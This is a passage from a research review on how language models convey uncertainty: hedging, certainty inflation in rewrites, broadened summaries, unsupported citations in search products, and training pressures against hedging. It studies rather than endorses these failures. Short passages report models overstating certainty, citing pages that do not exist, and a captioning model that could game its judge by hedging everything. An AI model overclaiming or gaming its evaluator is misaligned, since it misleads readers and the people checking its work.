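Models had more trouble with medical evidence when it was uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind published reviews. Even frontier models of the time reached a different conclusion from the review in at least 37% of cases, and the models were no more sceptical of studies with design flaws.

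### Settled, contested and unstudied questions

The earliest test of whether models can tell settled claims from tentative ones used the IPCC's evidence-based confidence ratings. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 IPCC statements that ended with a rating of low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the ratings from 300 statements and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL to supply them. GPT-4 did best, getting 47.0% right when given four examples. Three non-experts averaged 36.3%.

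All three models rated low-confidence statements too highly, on average above "medium". But GPT-4's average error over all statements was less than a tenth of a level, so it must also have rated some of the best-supported statements too low. For each step up in the experts' rating, GPT-4's average rating rose by only about a third of a step. If a model hedged according to ratings like these, its wording would vary far less than the evidence does.

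Some of GPT-4's success may have come from memorization. Both OpenAI models distinguished confidence levels better in the IPCC report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than in the two published later. Lacombe and colleagues note that the reports also cover different subjects, so they could not tell whether the models were recalling the levels or judging the statements. The models answered that they didn't know for at most 4% of statements, but the prompt had described them as knowledgeable. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) later tested newer models on the same statements and found that too much reasoning worsened the calibration of their ratings.

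Two studies look at wording directly, but each covers only one side of the comparison. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how three models discuss settled science with users who express scepticism. None of the models responded by presenting the science as an open debate. In one, a Llama model, the use of language asserting a scientific consensus almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the paper's scale. Hedging hardly changed. The evidence was the same whether or not the user was sceptical, so a model can sound more certain for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

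The other study concerns contested questions, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or why Bronze Age societies collapsed. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for patterns in a model's behaviour. In one trial, a Gemini model looked for kinds of contested question that GPT-4o mini often answered without any hedge from a fixed list. A kind of question counted as a pattern if significantly more than 33% of the answers to it had no such hedge. The search found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up on 100 new questions.

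This is good evidence that GPT-4o mini often leaves answers to contested questions entirely unhedged, since a single "may" anywhere would have counted as a hedge. It doesn't show how often that happens overall, because the search targeted such cases. The 33% threshold was an assumption about how often a well-calibrated model would hedge, and a list of hedges may miss phrases such as "historians disagree". Madras and colleagues report no comparable results for settled questions, so the model may leave answers to those unhedged just as often.

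Research on questions with no known answer has mostly measured whether models decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining, and reasoning training made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often answer unsolvable ones anyway.

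Declining to answer is different from reporting that nobody has studied a question. The athlete on the contraceptive pill would learn more from hearing that the two-hour rule is untested than from a refusal. Nobody seems to have published a test that checks models' answers about whether a study exists against a literature search.

### What a test within one answer would need

A direct test could use UNCLE's method of fixing in advance what an answer must cover, but choose claims that differ in how well research supports them. One prompt might ask for a paragraph on how caffeine works, whether the CYP1A2 gene matters, whether people who metabolise caffeine slowly should take it earlier before a race, and whether that advice changes for someone on the contraceptive pill. Experts would grade the claims without seeing the model's answer, using only research published before the model's training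 cutoff. For the unstudied claims, they would need to document a literature search. The test should also include equally specific claims that researchers have studied. Otherwise, a model could score well by writing "no trial has tested this" about anything obscure.

Researchers would need to distinguish whether a model is responding to the evidence for a claim or to the words in it. They could first test whether a word-counting program can predict the evidence grades from the claims. If it can, a model could vary its wording correctly by reacting to the same words. Claims whose grade has changed, such as the one about aspirin, would help because the claim's wording can stay the same while the evidence changes.

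They would also have to measure the model's confidence in each claim and compare claims with similar confidence but different support. People write more about well-studied subjects, so models probably know those subjects better. Without this comparison, a model that hedged whenever it was unsure would therefore appear to hedge according to the evidence. The most revealing case would be a weakly supported claim that the model is confident in, as it might be with the gene claim.

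Researchers could score a model's wording by comparing claims in pairs, as with confidence, and counting how often the better-supported claim sounds more certain. They would have to score descriptions of the evidence, such as "no trial has tested this", separately from how certain a claim sounds.

Like the prompt in Sadi and colleagues' study, the main version of the prompt should not mention uncertainty, because most users don't ask models to express it. A second version with an instruction to mark weak evidence would show whether a model that writes in an even tone can't distinguish well-supported claims from weakly supported ones, or can but doesn't mark the difference by default.

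## What happens to uncertainty when an answer is built from sources?

Many chatbots now search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. Scientists and doctors have often marked which findings in those pages are tentative, so a model could copy the distinction instead of grading the evidence itself. It can only do so if it keeps the hedges when it rewrites, summarises and combines the text.

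### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested the simplest of these steps. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 findings from scientific papers or report them in the style of *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for a patient. In one report, a radiologist had listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible reason for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase named the disease as the cause.

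A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its original, without labels, and rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded either more or less certain than the original.

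| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The test compares the model's wording with the source's. It does not measure whether a finding is true or how good the evidence for it is, so a model that copied an overclaim would get full marks.

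People often disagree about whether a rewrite has changed a sentence's certainty. When 129 annotators judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge model's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, so it is at least as good a proxy for readers as a single annotator. But some readers would see no change in many of the rewrites it flagged. Its mistakes could also inflate the rates, because every verdict other than a tie counts as a change. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news texts that people had written about these findings. This is roughly comparable with the models' 44% to 75%, since the human writers had other aims and more context.

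The direction of the changes is better evidence than the totals, because random mistakes by the judge would be equally likely to go either way. Most models made sentences sound more certain than their source, which is called certainty inflation, 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 showed no such tendency on scientific findings, and Llama weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them.

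### Why inflation flattens an answer

When models overstate certainty, they do so mostly in tentative sentences. Four of the five models strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones. Both changes narrow the gap between tentative and settled claims, whereas making every sentence slightly more certain would still let readers tell which claims were weakest.

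An article on caffeine might state flatly that caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, but say only that a gene variant "may" change how much caffeine helps. If a rewrite turns "may change" into "changes", the two claims sound equally settled, even though the writer was less sure of the second.

Belem and colleagues had models rewrite most of the sentences one at a time, so their main results only suggest that this happens within an answer. They also had the models paraphrase, simplify and summarise 500 whole abstracts. The judge found a change in 15% to 25% of the claims it could match between versions, and the models strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. The researchers checked the first procedure against human ratings, but not this one.

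Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better. In news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. The models also differed in the direction of the changes. GPT-5.4 strengthened 15.1% of findings and weakened about twice as many, while Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened 49.9% and weakened about 20%. Models therefore often, but not always, inflate certainty, so a reader can't correct for it by toning down whatever a model writes.

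Belem and colleagues found that instructions only partly helped. They told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of changed findings from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the instruction about certainty, the models strengthened findings about as often as they weakened them. About 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source, but a developer who looked only at average certainty might miss this because the errors cancel out. Errors cancel in the same way when researchers average confidence over a whole answer.

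The models do not seem to have replaced the scientists' confidence with their own. Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each finding, and compared the answers with how the models had changed the finding's certainty when rewriting it. The two were only weakly correlated, at about −0.1.

### Passing text from model to model

Some systems rewrite the same material several times, for example when one model summarises a page and another turns the summary into a report. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, claims continued to be strengthened in later paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This may be because the radiology text had about three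 times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, which gave the models more to remove, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash was told 100 times to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. The researchers marked 26 details in one starting text, a 195-word news story about a library renovation, and on average fewer than nine remained at the end. The city's name always survived. Half the hedges were gone after one step, but the story had only two, and one of them, "acknowledged concerns", barely counts as a hedge. Claims such as a councillor's view that the timetable was unrealistic vanished just as fast. The experiment shows that details disappear, but it is weak evidence that the remaining claims lose their hedges.

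Their second experiment is more informative about tone. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same content but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "biological certainty". The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they all scored near 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5%. The two most cautious versions gained 1.7 points on average, and the three most assertive lost 2.3.

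This looks different from the upward tilt that Belem and colleagues found, but a uniformly lukewarm tone also makes weak claims hard to spot. Because each text in the experiment had a single tone, the results don't directly show that strong and weak claims within one text converge. All the chains also used one model, and few real systems would relay a text 100 times.

Disagreement also faded. Another starting text described three views of how organisations should handle personal data, each introduced with a phrase such as "one perspective emphasizes". By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The source's statement that every approach involves trade-offs survived in some form in 59% of the chains. Phrases like these serve as hedges for disputed claims, and a reader who sees only the final text may not learn about the dispute.

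### Summaries that broaden a finding

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate the evidence by leaving out whom the researchers studied and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They compared each summary's conclusions with those of the original and coded three ways of broadening them: turning a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

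One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make.

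The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
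| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and with only 100 summaries the test could easily have missed a real difference. Prompting for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model that received the prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

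The models also did worse than people on full articles. Experts had already summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. These experts were writing for other experts, so journalists or press officers might have done worse.

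Some of the coded changes are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of one type, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would take to mean much more. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged only whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was justified. They note that the broadened claims often contained "suggests" or "may", so a check that only counted hedges would miss much of the problem. The omitted details also matter for judging how well a claim is supported, since reviewers lower an evidence grade when a trial's patients differ from the ones they have in mind.

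Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of broad conclusions at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. But Belem and colleagues later found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty, mostly increases, more common in all five models they tested. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so a setting that makes broad conclusions less likely may not preserve a summary's hedges.

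### What search does to the tone

The text a search tool finds may already state a result with more certainty than the full paper does. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a chatbot may have only the abstract to work from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model rated the statement in the abstract as stronger than the one in the discussion section, where scientists usually set out their doubts. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

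Search tools are also poor at telling a fact from a rumour. Many of them turn sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and look for those closest to the query. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compared versions of a sentence stating that a user named Alice had administrator access. Versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92 for similarity to the original, about the same as a confident paraphrase (0.90). Adding that nobody had verified the claim lowered the score to 0.73. A simple classifier could still tell from the embeddings whether a sentence was hedged, but hedging hardly affected the similarity score. *Manufactured Confidence* traces the loss of hedging to a later step, in which an AI agent condenses its notes into a memory.

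A model's answers contain fewer hedges when it searches the web. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o mini. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its answers without web search and 1.5% with it. They made up 1.0% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, but by less, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 without search to 0.49 in both search products.

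The two GPT-4o mini figures make the fairer comparison, because AI Overviews come from a different model and appeared for only 58% of the queries. Even in that comparison, fewer hedges may be appropriate, because a model that finds a date on a reliable page has less reason to write "probably" than one that relies on memory. Huang and colleagues compared systems with one another but didn't compare the hedges in each answer with those in its sources, so they can't tell whether a loss of hedges was justified.

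### What a citation shows

Answers from search products come with citations, which might show differences in support that the wording hides. A reader who saw a strong source behind one claim and none behind the next could trust the first more. This works only if each link leads to a real page that supports the claim and is itself good evidence.

Most links in the answers work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems and found that 5% to 18% did not work, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% neither worked nor had a copy in the Internet Archive, which suggests that the pages never existed. The worst system was the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps to write a long report and gave the most links, at 113 per question. Dead links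 are fairly easy to fix. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could check their own links with a small program, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though the program could not classify another 10% to 20%.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and used a language model to check every statement against every listed source. A statement counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it. They defined citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source backed the attached statement. For the 168 questions on debated issues, the model also scored how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it scored 5 and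 gave only one side of the debate.

Perplexity's standard search sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers to debated questions, and more than 83% were one-sided. Bing's chatbot and You.com expressed less confidence when answering such questions. The table gives percentages for GPT-5's web search and five products that do longer research.

| Product | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
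|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| You.com Deep Research | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

A restrained tone did not indicate good support, since the two products with the fewest overconfident answers had the most unsupported statements. GPT-5 Deep Research had far better support but more overconfident answers. However, the highest figures for unsupported statements are hard to reconcile with the other results. By the published averages, a Copilot answer had about 11 citations, 62% of them accurate, but fewer than one supported relevant statement. This may be because most of the cited statements were not counted as relevant to the question. The model's ratings of support also agreed only moderately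 with people's (a correlation of 0.62).

*DeepTRACE* gives each answer a single confidence score, so it can't show whether the unsupported statements in an answer sounded less certain than the supported ones. That comparison would need a confidence score for each statement, but *DeepTRACE* already has the rest of the data.

A newer and larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), found much better support. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims against the pages that Google's summaries cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Everyday searches are probably easier than the debates and expert questions in *DeepTRACE*, so the gap doesn't show how much the products have improved. The audit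 also did not score tone. Still, about one claim in nine had a citation that failed to support it, and those claims look the same as the supported ones.

Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources was only weakly related to whether they supported the claims, so using more credible sources would not alone make the claims match them. The researchers scored credibility by website, which is a poor measure of the strength of a particular study. One medical journal's website may carry both a trial of 30 people and a trial of 30,000. Other audits of sources are similarly coarse. In one that *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) summarises, 71% to 86% of the sources that AI assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another, a detector classified as AI-generated about 16% of the cited pages it could read.

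None of these audits tests whether a cited source is strong evidence for the claim. For example, a model could repeat Leng and colleagues' unqualified claim about the caffeine gene and cite their review. The sentence would pass both checks even though the evidence is thin and conflicting. Citing five such reviews would look stronger, even if all of them relied on the same 32 slow metabolisers. Few readers would discover this. According to a Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite, people clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits.

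Like hedges, citations can be lost before an answer reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised a single document made errors in 1% to 15% of sentences, but one that summarised all the results of a search at once made them in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the report introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of these errors were statements that the agent's notes didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Telling the agent to avoid uncited notes and giving it original excerpts instead of summaries raised the share of properly cited claims by about 5%.

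### A record of how each claim is supported

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that research agents keep a graph linking each claim to its evidence, with nodes for sources, reasoning steps and final claims. A source node holds the relevant excerpt, not just an address. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links carry a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the first node's text implies the second's. The paper defines four measures on this graph.

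| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source implies the claim ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between them |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

Soundness is close to *DeepTRACE*'s citation accuracy. Unlike ordinary citation checks, the third measure would require the record for the gene claim to include both the trial in which genotype made a significant difference and the large trial in which it did not. A system that cited only the favourable trial would lose marks if it had also retrieved the other, but not if its search had missed it.

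The record would also show that the claim about slow metabolisers on the contraceptive pill is an inference. The claim's path would join two sources through a step of reasoning, and a reader could see that neither source tests the combination. The coverage score would not show this, because a claim the model inferred can also have a complete path.

Rasheed and colleagues have not tested a working system. They illustrate the measures with a constructed example in which one answer scores between 0 and 0.33 on the first three and a better-documented answer scores 1 on all of them. They expect several objections, including that larger models will make such records unnecessary and that the graphs would cost too much. Their reply to the first is convincing, since a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. On cost, they reply that automatic checks are cheaper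 than hours of expert reading, but this depends on the checks working. Automatic checks of support so far match human judgments only moderately to fairly well, and a missed contradiction would make a disputed claim look settled.

The supporting score does not measure the strength of the evidence. A review that flatly states the gene claim would score close to 1, because it fully implies the claim. Rasheed and colleagues want the record to also include the reliability of each source, but none of their four measures uses it. To separate the gene claim from the receptor claim, a developer would have to add the information a guideline panel considers, such as the number of participants, the study design and whether several sources rest on the same data. The model would then have to reflect that information in its wording, because a reader who never opens the record sees only the wording.

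## Why do models write in an even tone?

A language model first learns to continue ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. It then learns from example answers to requests (instruction tuning) and usually, after that, from ratings of its own answers. Developers compare the finished models on standard tests and try to raise their scores. Researchers have suggested that each of these stages discourages hedging, but the evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

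### Hedges in the example answers

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, looked for the cause in instruction-tuning data. They counted hedges and "strengtheners" (phrases of certainty such as "I'm sure") in 10,000 examples from each of four public collections. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. But in every collection except Aya, most of the expressions they counted were neutral or ambiguous.

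This evidence is correlational. Ulmer and colleagues did not add hedges to a collection and train a model on it to see whether the model's tone changed. Their count also leaves out claims with no marker, which make a tone even. A collection could also have few hedges because most of its questions are easy.

The researchers found that the markers most common in public text also tend to be the most common in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. They could not tell whether the models had been trained on those texts.

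### Plain answers score best with raters

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to trace the tone to a particular stage of training. They first asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, 284 exam-style multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% or 6% of the answers contained any phrase about certainty. Prompts that requested such phrases raised the share to 65%, but six of the nine models then used significantly more strengtheners (phrases expressing certainty) than hedges (phrases expressing doubt). Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The phrases were therefore informative, but nearly half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

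The researchers then tested how people respond to these phrases. In a trivia game about obscure capital cities, 25 participants in the United States saw only the opening of an answer from an AI helper called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 10% of the time when the answer opened with a hedge. They did so nearly 90% of the time when it opened with either a strengthener or a plain phrase such as "The answer is", so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

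Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. They won a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. In the first group, Marvin's wording always matched whether its answer was right, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when the wording was reliable again. The third group saw five correct answers with hedges instead. Their accuracy was 66% at first but recovered to 98%. Misplaced certainty therefore had a more lasting effect on accuracy than misplaced doubt, at least in these small groups, from which the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players.

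Zhou and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training to find where the preference for certainty starts. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's davinci was only pretrained, and text-davinci-002 had also learned from example answers. Both used more hedges than strengtheners. Text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, used more strengtheners than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

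This comparison is evidence against example answers being the main cause, since text-davinci-002 had learned from them and still favoured hedges. But it is correlational too, because the models may have differed in other ways. It also measures only the balance between two kinds of phrase, not how often a model uses neither.

The ratings show only a slight bias towards an even tone, with neither hedges nor strengtheners. In four public collections of compared answers, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters may have rejected some of the hedged answers for other faults, since a writer who hedges often knows less. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the raters did not favour expressions of certainty.

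Zhou and colleagues got a much clearer result from a reward model trained on these collections. They had it score answers to questions about capital cities with 30 different openings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with strengtheners 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86.

That reward model was weak, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested it alongside four stronger ones in *One Bias After Another*. They gave each reward model the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five preferred the version without the hedge. Their accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer had the hedge.

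A preference for unhedged correct answers would be reasonable by itself. Suppose a hedge lowers a model's reward by 0.2 points when its answer is right and raises it by 0.5 points when its answer is wrong. The model then gains by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below about 71%. But if the hedge lowers the reward in both cases, as it tended to do in this test, hedging reduces the model's reward however doubtful the answer is.

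The evidence about reward models is experimental, because only the wording changed. Applying it to the tone of a chatbot is a plausible inference, but Fein and colleagues did not test it by training a language model on these rewards. Their hedge also covered an entire short answer. A reward model might score a long answer differently if the hedge applied only to its weakest claim.

Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models in which another model judges the claims in each caption. A captioning model could game the judge by hedging everything, so the researchers cut its reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Five excess hedges leave 61% of the reward. The concern is justified, but the penalty depends on the number of hedges and not on whether the hedged details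 are uncertain. A caption that rightly hedges many details of a blurred photograph would lose reward too.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests developers use to compare models, because those tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points per question by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Any guess that might be right raises the expected score, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know.

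Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers against a rubric. The researchers think "I don't know" may still score lower there than a passable answer containing invented facts.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

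$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for two models, one with a 20% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 20% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
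| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) "I don't know" always scores zero, so at a threshold of 0.9 even the second model should decline to answer.

The case against the tests is an argument, supported by a tally of how those tests are marked. Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. The researchers did not train one model under two marking schemes and compare the results. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. This result fits the theory but could have other causes.

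The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone. On most of these tests, "probably B" would earn the same point as "B", as long as the marker accepts the wording. Right-or-wrong marking therefore gives a model a reason to answer, but no reason to add or drop the "probably". A model that has learned from its ratings to write plainly would lose nothing on the tests by continuing to do so. Kalai and colleagues analyze only whether a model answers at all. They treat a biography with one or more false statements as a single error, although they note that it would be natural to count degrees of error.

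### Confidence that is too high to begin with

A model could also write evenly because it is highly confident in almost every claim, in which case even wording would accurately reflect its confidence. Two experiments from 2026 show how a model's confidence can rise without its answers becoming more accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with an answer already filled in. They measured each model's confidence in the answer when it appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own.

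| How researchers measured confidence | Average rise, six open models | Rise, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The researchers tried all four options for each question, so many of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they came from the user. The models were overconfident in both cases, but much more so in the first. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may account for part of the effect. For example, one asked for a percentage for "your answer" and the other for "the answer".

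Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the open models before and after instruction tuning. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the tuned models answered in the usual chat format. This agrees with Terranova and colleagues' finding, but comparing finished models can't show which part of the tuning is responsible.

None of these measurements concern wording. They matter most for a chatbot that rereads its draft to decide where to hedge, because it would probably miss some doubtful claims. The researchers suggest presenting the draft to the model as if the user had written it.

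The second experiment, in *The Cost of Reasoning*, examines why reasoning about an image raises the probability a model assigns to its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The researchers took 3,900 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B's answer had already appeared in its reasoning, hid every mention of it, and recalculated the answer's probability. They measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Hiding the answer raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model scored without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

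This is good experimental evidence that the reasoning inflates the answer's probability by revealing the answer in advance, but it is weaker evidence about tone. The model's rating of its own answer and the agreement between repeated answers did not rise in the same systematic way, so a model that used either to decide when to hedge could avoid the problem. Text-only models may also behave differently.

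### Is the even tone a matter of register?

Encyclopedias and textbooks also leave out how well most of their claims are supported, and few readers would call them overconfident. A chatbot may simply be answering factual questions in the style people usually use for such answers. If so, we wouldn't need ratings or tests to explain the even tone.

Ulmer and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that the frequency of hedges and strengtheners varies between kinds of text, such as news, books and online comments. They also put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When the models played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

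The questions were the same in each setting, so this is experimental evidence that register affects hedging. It also shows that the models can hedge far more than they usually do. But the extra hedges were not reliably in the right places. The match between the models' expressed certainty and the correctness of their answers varied drastically between settings.

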